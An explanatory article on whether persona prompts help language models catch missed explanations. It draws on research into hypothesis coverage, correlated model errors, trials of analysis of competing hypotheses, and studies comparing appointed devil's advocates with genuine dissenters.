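# Does prompting AI to adopt alternative perspectives reduce analytic blind spots?

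## What an analytic blind spot is and how a perspective prompt works

An analytic blind spot is a relevant explanation, piece of evidence or error that an analysis misses without its author noticing. A perspective prompt is an instruction to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to reason from a viewpoint other than its default one. The model takes on a persona, which may be a profession, a character, a member of some group or an opponent. A user might ask for a sceptical auditor's verdict, or tell the model to plan as the enemy's chief of staff would. People write such prompts hoping to catch what a plain answer leaves out. Intelligence agencies have long wanted their analysts to catch such omissions, and much of the vocabulary for the problem comes from those agencies.

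Suppose a neighbouring state has moved several brigades to the border, and an analyst must explain why. The troops may be there for an exercise, to frighten the country across the border into a concession, to prepare an invasion, or to police a restless border province. The analyst's report can fail by never mentioning internal policing. It can mention all four explanations and still misjudge them, for instance by treating the arrival of field hospitals as routine. Or it can rest on a mistake that every reviewer also makes, such as believing that the neighbour's army cannot supply an invasion before spring. These failures need to be measured separately, because a method that repairs one may leave the others unchanged.

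### Explanations missing from the list

Coverage is the share of the relevant explanations that an analysis includes:

coverage = relevant explanations included ÷ all relevant explanations

An analyst who discusses only an exercise and coercion has a coverage of 2/4, or 50 percent.

People do badly on this measure. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) compared participants' explanations with a minimal list of the three most plausible ones for each problem. Only 19.9 percent of participants produced all three, half produced at least two, and 92 percent produced at least one, which works out to an average coverage of about 54 percent. Participants also thought their lists were much more complete than they were. The researchers traced both failings to memory. People seemed to retrieve an explanation using only two or three of the available facts as cues. Someone who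 starts from the tanks and the bridging equipment will readily think of an invasion, but the riot vans mentioned further down may never prompt another explanation.

Even experts have trouble noticing when something is missing. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. For one group, the experimenters removed three major branches. The mechanics in that group should have moved those failures to "all other problems", but they raised their estimate for that category by only half as much as needed. Non-mechanics did worse.

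The denominator of the fraction is hard to determine because nobody has a complete list of reasons for moving troops. Researchers either ask experts to draw one up or use artificial problems for which a computer can list every valid answer. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used artificial problems to test language models, with puzzles about causal graphs, three-dimensional structures and gene interactions. As the set of valid explanations grew, the models recovered a smaller share of it, even when the explanations they gave were still valid. An answer can therefore have a large blind spot even if everything in it is correct.

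### Evidence given the wrong weight

An analyst with full coverage still has to decide how likely each explanation is. One simple measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the probabilities given and the correct ones. Suppose two analysts both list all four explanations. The first assigns 70 percent to an exercise, 20 to coercion, 5 to invasion and 5 to policing. The second assigns 40, 15, 40 and 5. If the neighbour invades, the first analyst's average error is 47.5 percentage points and the second's is 30. A single case proves little, since events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty. A proper test needs many questions, or an artificial one whose correct probabilities can be calculated.

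Heuer lists several ways analysts misjudge the weight of evidence. Vivid, concrete information influences them more than dull statistics of greater value. Reports that agree make them more confident, even when the reports are redundant, as when three accounts of a convoy all come from the same lorry driver. Analysts also tend to treat a doubtful report as either true or false. If a report of invasion orders has a 75 percent chance of being true, and true orders would mean a 75 percent chance of invasion, this reasoning supports only about a 56 percent chance of invasion. An analyst who accepts the report as true will say 75 percent. Some evidence, such as full troop trains, deserves almost no weight because analysts would expect to see it under any of the four explanations.

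### Errors that reviewers share

A second opinion helps when the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. A shared error is a mistake that several answers or reviewers make together, so that comparing them does not reveal it. Its measure is how often they are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the case in which two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

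P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The product p₁p₂ is the share of false claims that two models would both get wrong by chance, and any overlap beyond it comes from a tendency to fail on the same claims. If models with error rates of 10 and 5 percent err independently, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of false claims, and the less accurate model exposes nine in ten of the better one's errors. If their errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong on 5 percent, and the less accurate model exposes none of the better one's errors. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises the shared error rate to about 2.5 percent, five times the rate under independence. The answers alone don't show how much the errors overlap, because agreement looks the same whether the models are right or wrong.

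Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered legal questions wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. Better models may not solve this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

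Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They used two methods to read the judgments of 15 models from the models' internal activity. With the first, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent for mixed pairs. With the second, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent against 8.4. Individual accuracy varied much more from pair to pair and mattered more than family. This is a particular concern for perspective prompts, because a panel of personas usually runs on a single model and so has even less independence.

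### Why agencies adopted structured techniques

A structured analytic technique is a written step-by-step procedure that intelligence analysts use to test their reasoning. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In other techniques, a devil's advocate argues against the favoured view, or a red team challenges an assessment, often by thinking as the opponent. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), such methods were largely optional until two intelligence failures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the judgments about Iraqi weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion.

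The failure to anticipate the 11 September attacks was partly a failure to consider the possibility. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, and had not looked at the question from the enemy's perspective. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration, however, had listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among their scenarios in August 1999. They judged it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners, which they assumed was al Qaeda's aim. The commission concluded that the methods the government had developed since Pearl Harbor for warning of surprise attack "were not really tried".

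On Iraq, the problem was more in how the evidence was weighed. The *Los Angeles Times* article *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported a Senate committee's July 2004 findings that analysts had treated ambiguous intercepts and satellite photographs as compelling and had discarded information that did not fit. Collectors, analysts and managers all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and they did not use the formal mechanisms for challenging such a presumption.

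Within months, the U.S. Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 told the new Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", or red-team analysis, "as appropriate". That wording is looser than the mandate for structured techniques that Mandel and colleagues describe. Section 1019 added regular reviews of finished reports, partly to check whether they included alternative analyses. Structured techniques became a standard part of analysts' training, and other Western countries, including Britain, made similar reforms.

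Testing of these techniques lagged well behind their use. Mandel and colleagues write that agencies adopted most of them because they looked sensible and agencies believed they must be better than nothing. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) likewise found, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, that the methods had received little systematic evaluation. The question of whether such methods work now arises again with language models. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an essay in the CIA's journal, Debora Pfaff (2026) warns that AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation. Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgment, and keeping devil's advocacy and structured techniques, but offers no experiment to show that this would work.

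### What a perspective prompt does to a model

A language model produces text in small pieces, each about a word or part of a word long. At every step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A perspective prompt adds words to the start of the text, which changes the probabilities without changing the weights. Because each new piece becomes part of the text, an early shift in wording can affect the rest of the answer.

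One theory of why a few words have so much effect comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In training, a model meets many sorts of document, and to continue any one of them well it has to infer what sort it is. The theory treats a prompt as evidence about this hidden "concept". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the same idea, which one can write as a sum over concepts c:

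P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, c) × P(c | prompt)

A prompt that begins "You are a historian of this country's internal conflicts" raises the probability of concepts associated with such historians' writing. The answer is then more likely to include explanations common in that writing, such as internal policing. The 2021 paper proved its results for a simplified model of training data and for prompts made of worked examples, so applying them to personas is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

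The sum also indicates that a persona only redistributes weight among things the model has already learned. Asking the model to answer as a historian does not give it a new satellite image, and if nothing in the model connects these troops with unrest in the province, the new role will not supply the connection. One easily overlooked exception is that the prompt itself can contain a hint. Telling the model to answer as the neighbour's interior minister strongly suggests internal policing, and whoever chose that role deserves the credit for the idea.

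A model's default answer about a border crisis probably uses only part of what the model could produce on the subject, and a perspective prompt might bring out some of the rest. But the persona may change only the tone, so that the general sounds blunt and the diplomat cautious while both overlook the same thing. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies crediting role prompts with better reasoning and another finding no reliable gain on factual questions.

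### What a fair test needs

Suppose a model answers the border question under five personas, and at least one answer mentions internal policing. To tell whether the personas made the difference, we need a baseline prompt, which gives the same model the same task with no persona or special technique. One baseline answer is not enough, because models usually pick each piece of text partly at random, so their answers differ from one run to the next. If a plain answer mentions internal policing one time in five, then the probability that at least one of five independent plain answers mentions it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Comparing five persona answers with a single plain answer would therefore make useless personas seem to raise the chance from 20 percent to 67 percent.

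A budget-matched control guards against this by giving the plain method as many model answers as the method under test, here five. When the task is to list explanations, the experimenter pools the five plain lists and compares them with the five persona lists. When a question has one right answer, a common control is self-consistency, which samples many independent answers from one model and takes the most common.

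Research on people shows how much pooling judgments can reduce error by itself. Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with four possible answers. A random half used ACH, while the others worked as they liked, much like a model given a baseline prompt. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100 percent, and averaged them across analysts. These steps reduced the mean absolute error by 61 percent without changing how any analyst reasoned. A panel of personas whose answers are averaged could show a similar gain even if the personas themselves contributed nothing to it.

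Another weakness of counting explanations is that a long enough list will cover almost anything. If a persona adds ten far-fetched reasons for the troop movement and one is relevant, coverage rises, but the analyst has to dismiss the other nine. A test of coverage should therefore also report how many of the added explanations were useful.

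## Analysis of competing hypotheses tested on people

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) requires an analyst to take each explanation seriously in turn instead of building a case for a favourite. People who prompt a model with a panel of personas hope it will do the same. Richards Heuer, the CIA analyst who devised ACH, called it a "surprisingly effective, proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Controlled trials have given that description little support. In the largest trial on working analysts, those who used ACH were better at telling which evidence was useful, but their conclusions were no more accurate.

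### The eight steps

The version that Mandel and colleagues gave to British analysts runs as follows.

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and draw a tentative conclusion. The hypothesis with the least against it ranks as the most likely.
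6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name things to watch for in future that would support or undermine them.

Applied to the border crisis, with invented ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Exercise | Coercion | Invasion | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
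| Full troop trains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Field hospitals | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Riot vans | −2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| State television shows the deployment | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | **−3** | **−3** |

The analyst drops the troop trains at the fourth step because they fit every explanation equally well. Coercion ranks first because it has the least evidence against it. At the sixth step, the analyst finds that this ranking depends on the broadcast. If the broadcast was a deception and the analyst removes it, the score against invasion is only −1, and invasion becomes the leading explanation.

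Heuer had analysts work across the rows, one item of evidence at a time, to counter confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for support for a favoured hypothesis and discount evidence against it. An analyst who works down the invasion column first may notice only the evidence that supports an invasion, such as the hospitals.

### Counting only the evidence against

The fifth step, which counts only negative ratings, has drawn the most criticism. Mandel and colleagues give an example with two hypotheses and five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Four items strongly support A, and almost nothing supports B. But A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks higher under ACH.

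Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, uses all five items. It starts from the prior odds, which express how likely A was compared with B before any of this evidence came in. It then multiplies them by a ratio for each independent item: how probable that item would be if A were true, divided by how probable it would be if B were true. Suppose the two hypotheses start level, each of the four supporting items favours A by 3 to 1, and the fifth favours B by 2 to 1. Then

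odds of A against B = 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × ½ = 40.5

If A and B are the only possibilities, A has a probability of about 98 percent. B would become more likely than A only if the fifth item favoured B by more than 81 to 1.

A single piece of evidence can sometimes refute a claim, as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Mandel and colleagues suspect that ACH's scoring rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's argument about such universal claims. Intelligence questions usually concern particular events, such as whether one country is building a weapon, and a single contrary report seldom settles them.

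ACH also has no step for considering the prior odds. If A had started at 1 percent, the same five items would raise it only to 29 percent. An analyst filling in the matrix would give the same ratings in both cases.

The method also does not define "consistent" or specify how much inconsistency warrants a −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5, but they differ in how readily they use −2 for B. The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, for −5, and the third gives B three ratings of −1, for −3. Under the scoring rule, the first analyst should prefer A, the second should call it a tie and the third should prefer B, although they read the evidence the same way.

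### A trial with British analysts

These arguments are theoretical, and a flawed rule might still help people who would otherwise reason worse. To test this, Mandel and colleagues wrote a problem whose correct probabilities they could calculate and gave it to 50 analysts on a training course, who had worked in the job for an average of 14 months. Half were randomly assigned to use ACH and received training in it before the experiment. The rest had no set method and received the ACH training afterward.

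The analysts read about a captive from a fictional region with four tribes, the Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo, which made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. They learned 12 facts about the captive, such as age group, languages and employment, and what share of each tribe had each characteristic. The captive had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could treat the facts as true. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46 percent probability that the captive was Conda, 31 percent Dengo, 15 percent Bango and 8 percent Acanda.

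| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error of the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 1) | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Share choosing the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with the clues' real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the difference in usefulness ratings was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in ACH's favour to 0.11 against it. There is therefore no sign that ACH greatly improved accuracy, and the trial was too small to determine whether ACH slightly reduced it.

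Judging by the totals, both groups handled probabilities badly. Only one of the four tribes could be right, so the probabilities should have totaled 100 percent, but the average ACH user's totaled 177 percent. ACH has no step for assigning probabilities or checking that they add up. When the researchers adjusted everyone's answers to total 100 percent, the gap in accuracy between the groups almost disappeared, so most of the ACH group's extra error came from inflated totals.

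The trial's most favorable result for ACH was on judging how useful each clue was. The researchers measured a clue's usefulness by how much knowing it improves the chance of naming the right tribe, and ACH users' ratings followed this measure closely. But this skill did not carry over into their conclusions. In the group without a set method, analysts who rated the clues better also tended to give more accurate probabilities, with a correlation of −0.42 between rating quality and error. Among ACH users the correlation was only −0.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows teaches analysts what each clue is worth, but that this knowledge is then lost when they apply the crude scoring rule. They offer this as speculation, since they had not predicted the pattern.

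### What the analysts did with the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the same analysts' written work to see how they reached their answers. Only three of the 25 ACH users took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 who did not use ACH. By the trial's figures, an analyst who weighed all 12 clues perfectly but ignored the tribes' sizes would pick the Acanda, at 36 percent, even though the Acanda are the least likely of the four.

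Most of the ACH group did not follow the scoring rule either. Five analysts counted only the evidence inconsistent with each hypothesis, as they had been trained to do, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one applied the ratings consistently from clue to clue. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. In the other group, which had no set method, this could be checked for 16 analysts, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched their work. Fourteen analysts in that group had drawn a matrix with hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, as ACH prescribes. The trial therefore compared a loose version of ACH with a group in which more than half had come up with part of the method themselves.

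The trial arguably did not test ACH as written, but agencies care about what analysts do after the training, and the agencies themselves depart from Heuer's method. For example, the British defence ministry's handbook tells analysts to score how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and to add up the scores, which is closer to Bayes' rule than Heuer's version is.

ACH made analysts more thorough, even though it did not lead to better answers here. Of the 25 who used it, 23 listed all 12 relevant clues, compared with 17 of the others. Fifteen ACH users also tested whether their conclusion depended on a few assumptions, compared with one of the others.

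### Correcting and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues got a much larger improvement by mathematically adjusting the analysts' probabilities. They first replaced each analyst's probabilities with the nearest set that added up to 100 percent. For example, if an analyst gave the tribes 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent, which total 120, the correction took five points off each. Across all 50 analysts, this lowered the mean error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected answers, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel, lowered it to 0.09, a total reduction of 61 percent. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging.

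The figure is less impressive than it sounds because the original answers were so poor. On the same measure, someone who read nothing and gave each tribe 25 percent would have an error of about 0.13, and someone who repeated the tribes' sizes, about 0.10. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random numbers reduced error by a similar amount, and they warn against calling the result the wisdom of crowds. Part of the improvement did depend on the analysts' knowledge. As more of their answers were averaged, the ranking of the four tribes got steadily closer to the correct one, which did not happen with random numbers.

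### Tests of confirmation bias

Heuer designed ACH to reduce bias, and it could do that without producing better probability estimates in a puzzle about tribes. An earlier experiment measured bias directly, using far messier evidence. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues asked 24 employees of a research company to explain the 1989 explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. A journal version followed in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author.

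Participants considered three explanations. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity might have set off the powder, or the gun captain might have planted a device. They received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds of 15, including conflicting expert testimony. After each round, they divided 100 points among the explanations to show their confidence in each. The ACH group used a matrix to rate each item against every explanation as it arrived. The others read the same material but filled in the matrix only at the end.

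The more confident participants were in an explanation, the more favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it, which should not happen if people judge evidence impartially. The correlation was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants rarely misread contrary evidence as support, but they gave more weight to items that favoured what they already believed.

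The averages combined novices and professionals, whose results differed. Among the half of participants who had worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference within the range of chance. Among the rest, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. This very large reduction is the strongest evidence that ACH can counter confirmation bias, but it comes from seven people who used the method and five who did not. The professionals, for whom Heuer intended ACH, did not measurably benefit, perhaps because they showed less bias to begin with.

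ACH did make one kind of mistake less one-sided, though no less frequent. Participants in both groups sometimes counted an item for or against an explanation it had no bearing on. In the last three rounds, those without ACH made this mistake in the explanation's favour in 61 of 78 cases. Those with ACH did so in 53 of 101, which is close to an even split.

Later experiments found no benefit. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Martha Whitesmith (2019) gave participants an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Maegherman and colleagues (2020) had 191 law students read about a suspect and choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias both preferred questions that could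 clear the suspect, and estimates of guilt did not differ between the two groups.

The law students' result suggests that people may not always have the bias that ACH is meant to correct. In 2024 Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested this idea on 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Each problem had two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The researchers arranged the markings so that participants' choices showed whether they counted only supporting evidence, only contrary evidence or both. About 66 percent counted both, 19 percent counted only supporting evidence, and 15 percent counted only contrary evidence, which is what ACH requires.

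Participants who weighed both supporting and contrary evidence also paid more attention to its quality. In another pair of problems, the researchers changed how credible the evidence was so that the better choice switched from one hypothesis to the other. Of these participants, 98 percent switched, compared with 73 percent of those who counted only supporting evidence and 33 percent of those who counted only contrary evidence. The last two groups were small. Every participant also saw the evidence in an ACH-style matrix, so the results do not show how analysts handle raw reports.

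The same paper tested the layout of the matrix on 161 university students and staff. Most people chose the answer that takes contrary evidence into account when each hypothesis had its own row, with the evidence running across the page, but not when the hypotheses were columns, as they are in ACH. The researchers think a row is easier to read and lets people consider one hypothesis at a time. If they are right, Heuer's layout makes it harder to see all the evidence against a hypothesis together.

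### The case for ACH

In a 2017 review of 12 structured techniques, Stephen Coulthart judged that ACH works and that the research behind it is highly credible. Mandel and colleagues call this verdict unwarranted because the studies available at the time were small, often lacked a proper control group and gave mixed results. In one of those studies, by the military researcher Robert Folker, structured hypothesis testing clearly helped analysts solve one problem but made little difference on another.

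Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion from Coulthart's. Across six experiments, they found little or no overall benefit and possible harm, though they allowed that some parts of the method might help. They advised agencies to stop requiring it. Mandel helped run several of the experiments under review, but the Iowa experiment, Whitesmith's and the one on law students came from other researchers, and none of those three found that ACH helped experienced analysts.

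The most favourable evidence from real intelligence work comes from a RAND Corporation study in which Artner and colleagues read 63 finished reports by U.S. agencies. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, and these generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, many of which assumed that current trends would continue. This is some evidence that structured techniques increase coverage, but little evidence about ACH, which was not among the techniques the researchers identified. Those were mainly alternative scenarios, brainstorming, lists of warning signs and checks of key assumptions. The techniques were also not assigned at random, so analysts may have chosen them for topics that already invited several scenarios. The researchers did not check whether the reports proved accurate, and they described the study as a pilot.

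Defenders also object that the tribe problem is nothing like real analysis, because analysts seldom receive exact percentages, a complete list of hypotheses or a source who cannot lie. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no good reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because one purpose of the matrix is to keep track of more evidence than a person can hold in mind, and 12 clues on a sheet of paper are easy to follow without it. The Iowa experiment, which used 60 items, addresses that point better, though it was small.

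Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tried to meet the objection by using the kind of language found in intelligence reports. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases included a background check that rated one answer "likely" or "highly likely", along with the views of two informants. Each informant had a NATO-style grade, from A1 (completely reliable source, completely credible information) to F3 (source of unknown reliability, possibly true information).

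Such a problem has no single correct answer, because people understand "likely" differently. The researchers therefore asked participants beforehand what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, and then used Bayes' rule to work out what those numbers implied. Take someone for whom "likely" means 75 percent, an F3 informant is right 55 percent of the time and an A1 informant 95 percent. The background check says the suspect is probably a street artist, the F3 informant agrees, and the A1 informant says gang member. Then

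odds of street artist against gang member = (75/25) × (55/45) × (5/95) ≈ 0.19

which makes the suspect 84 percent likely to be a gang member. A person who answers 60 percent has not followed through on their own assumptions.

ACH did not help people identify the hypothesis that Bayes' rule favoured. Both groups did so about 65 percent of the time. Their answers were also far too cautious. Participants' own assumptions implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from fifty-fifty, but their answers, once scaled to add up to 100 percent, were only 13 points away. When two cases had the same structure with the labels swapped, ACH users were slightly less consistent than the others, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant they considered no better than a coin toss still had about a third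 as much effect on their ratings as one they considered infallible.

This only partly answers the objection about realism. The participants were not analysts, those in the ACH group learned the method from a single slide and instructions along the way, and the experiment measured whether their judgments were coherent, not whether they were accurate. But the experiment does show that ACH can also produce poor results on problems without exact percentages.

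Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment they ran with David Irwin that is relevant to shared errors. ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. In the border crisis, three reports from the same lorry driver would fill three rows of the matrix, and each would add to the total score.

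### When the list of hypotheses is incomplete

In nearly all of these experiments, participants received the hypotheses (four tribes, three causes of an explosion, two kinds of graffiti writer), so they had almost no need to carry out the first step of ACH, identifying possible explanations. In the tribe problem, 23 of the 25 ACH users and all 25 of the others wrote down the four hypotheses they had been given. The trials are therefore good evidence about how ACH affects the way people weigh explanations, but not about whether it helps people discover them.

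Two small studies by Kretz and colleagues, summarised in a 2019 paper by Dhami and colleagues, come closest to testing discovery. Twenty-seven junior engineers used ACH or one of two other techniques, and the researchers counted the hypotheses they generated. ACH had no consistent advantage. The studies cannot show whether ACH is better than using no technique, because neither of the other techniques is mainly a way of testing hypotheses and some engineers in the comparison groups may have already known ACH.

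The procedure gives little reason to expect much help with blind spots, because it requires analysts to identify all the possible hypotheses but offers no way to find the ones they have not thought of. If nobody thinks of internal policing, the matrix for the border crisis contains only three hypotheses, and the riot vans count against all of them. A careful analyst might notice that an item fits none of the hypotheses and look for another explanation. The scoring rule does not prompt that search, because it only ranks the hypotheses against one another, and at least one always comes first however badly they all fit. A language model that fills in the matrix by the same rule would have the same problem.

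Working with people who hold different views may do more to reduce confirmation bias. In another experiment that Dhami and colleagues summarise, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members began with similar beliefs. This is only weak evidence because there were so few groups. Since they all used ACH, it can't explain the difference, which most plausibly came from disagreement among members.

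## Appointed devil's advocates compared with real dissenters

A group whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate, who need not believe their own objections, whereas an authentic dissenter holds the opposing view. The Catholic Church has tried both. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) that in 1587 the Church began assigning someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and that it dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud.

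In experiments, groups with an appointed advocate have mostly done better than groups that nobody challenged, but worse than groups with a real dissenter.

### How an objection is meant to help

Suppose every analyst in a group thinks a neighbouring country's brigades are on exercise. They will tend to look for reports that fit this view. If a colleague argues that an invasion is coming, the others must find out why the country moved its field hospitals before they can answer. They may then come across evidence they would otherwise have skipped. If they cannot explain it, they should become less sure that the brigades are only on exercise.

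Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) tested part of this mechanism in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*. German students formed groups of three whose members already agreed on whether pupils should finish school a year earlier. After making a preliminary decision, each group saw one-sentence summaries of ten articles, five on each side, and marked the ones it wanted to read. The researchers measured bias as the number of supporting articles chosen minus the number of opposing ones.

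Half the groups expected to write an essay defending their decision, and half expected to rebut objections in a written debate. The researchers also varied the groups' confidence by having members list reasons they were well qualified to judge the question or reasons they would find it difficult.

| Average bias towards supporting articles | Expecting to write a defence | Expecting to rebut objections |
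|---|---|---|
| Moderately confident groups | 2.13 | −0.25 |
| Highly confident groups | 2.25 | 2.13 |

Expecting objections removed the bias, but only in groups that had some doubt. Highly confident groups still chose mostly supporting articles, although the opposing ones would have helped them prepare for the debate. Each condition had only eight groups, but an earlier experiment with 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants had a similar result. The trainees discussed whether Germany should have a professional army, and half the groups rated their certainty at ten out of ten. Groups expecting a debate did not choose a more balanced set of articles than those expecting to write an essay.

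An advocate who does not lower a group's confidence may therefore prompt little searching for information. Even the groups that asked for opposing articles may have wanted only to rebut them. The sessions ended before anyone read an article, so the experiments do not show whether reading them would have changed anyone's mind.

### The attempt to create the role after 1973

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, the CIA judged in its daily bulletin that neither side seemed intent on starting a war. Three days earlier, the CIA had reported a Syrian officer's explanation that his country was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before the war, told Henry Kissinger that analysis needed some automatic challenge to the consensus.

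Colby's staff began experimenting almost at once, and in January 1974 one of them played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the agencies. But when the staff interviewed current and former intelligence managers about making the role permanent, most opposed it. Some said the role pushes whoever plays it towards ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows that person is acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that analysts had no grounds for accepting. Many thought colleagues should challenge one another while drafting a paper instead of leaving the job to a separate office.

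In February 1975, Colby received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do great harm if wrong. No known record shows that he acted on it. A review panel created in 1977 took on some of the work, and in 1982 it described the technique's record as mixed and proposed trying it on one or two subjects. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a devil's advocate post only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the CIA's director also set up a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally.

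### The same words from a believer and an advocate

The managers' complaint about acting was a guess, and Nemeth and colleagues tested something close to it in two experiments published in 2001. In both, participants read identical arguments from either someone who believed them or someone playing devil's advocate.

In the first experiment, participants sat in groups of four at a table divided by partitions and communicated by computer. They discussed how much to award for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Earlier testing had shown that people favoured a low award, and every participant chose less than $150,000. The messages that seemed to come from the other three people were preprogrammed. Two of them always agreed with the participant. Depending on the condition, the third also agreed, argued sincerely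 for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers recorded which side each thought favoured and whether it was the person's own idea or a paraphrase of what they had read. People who had faced a real dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced the advocate had more thoughts defending the low award they had started with.

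Nemeth concludes in Spirituality & Health that a devil's advocate seems to do the opposite of what people want. That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. People who had heard a devil's advocate were more one-sided than people who had faced a real dissenter, but that does not show that they were more one-sided than people who had heard no objection.

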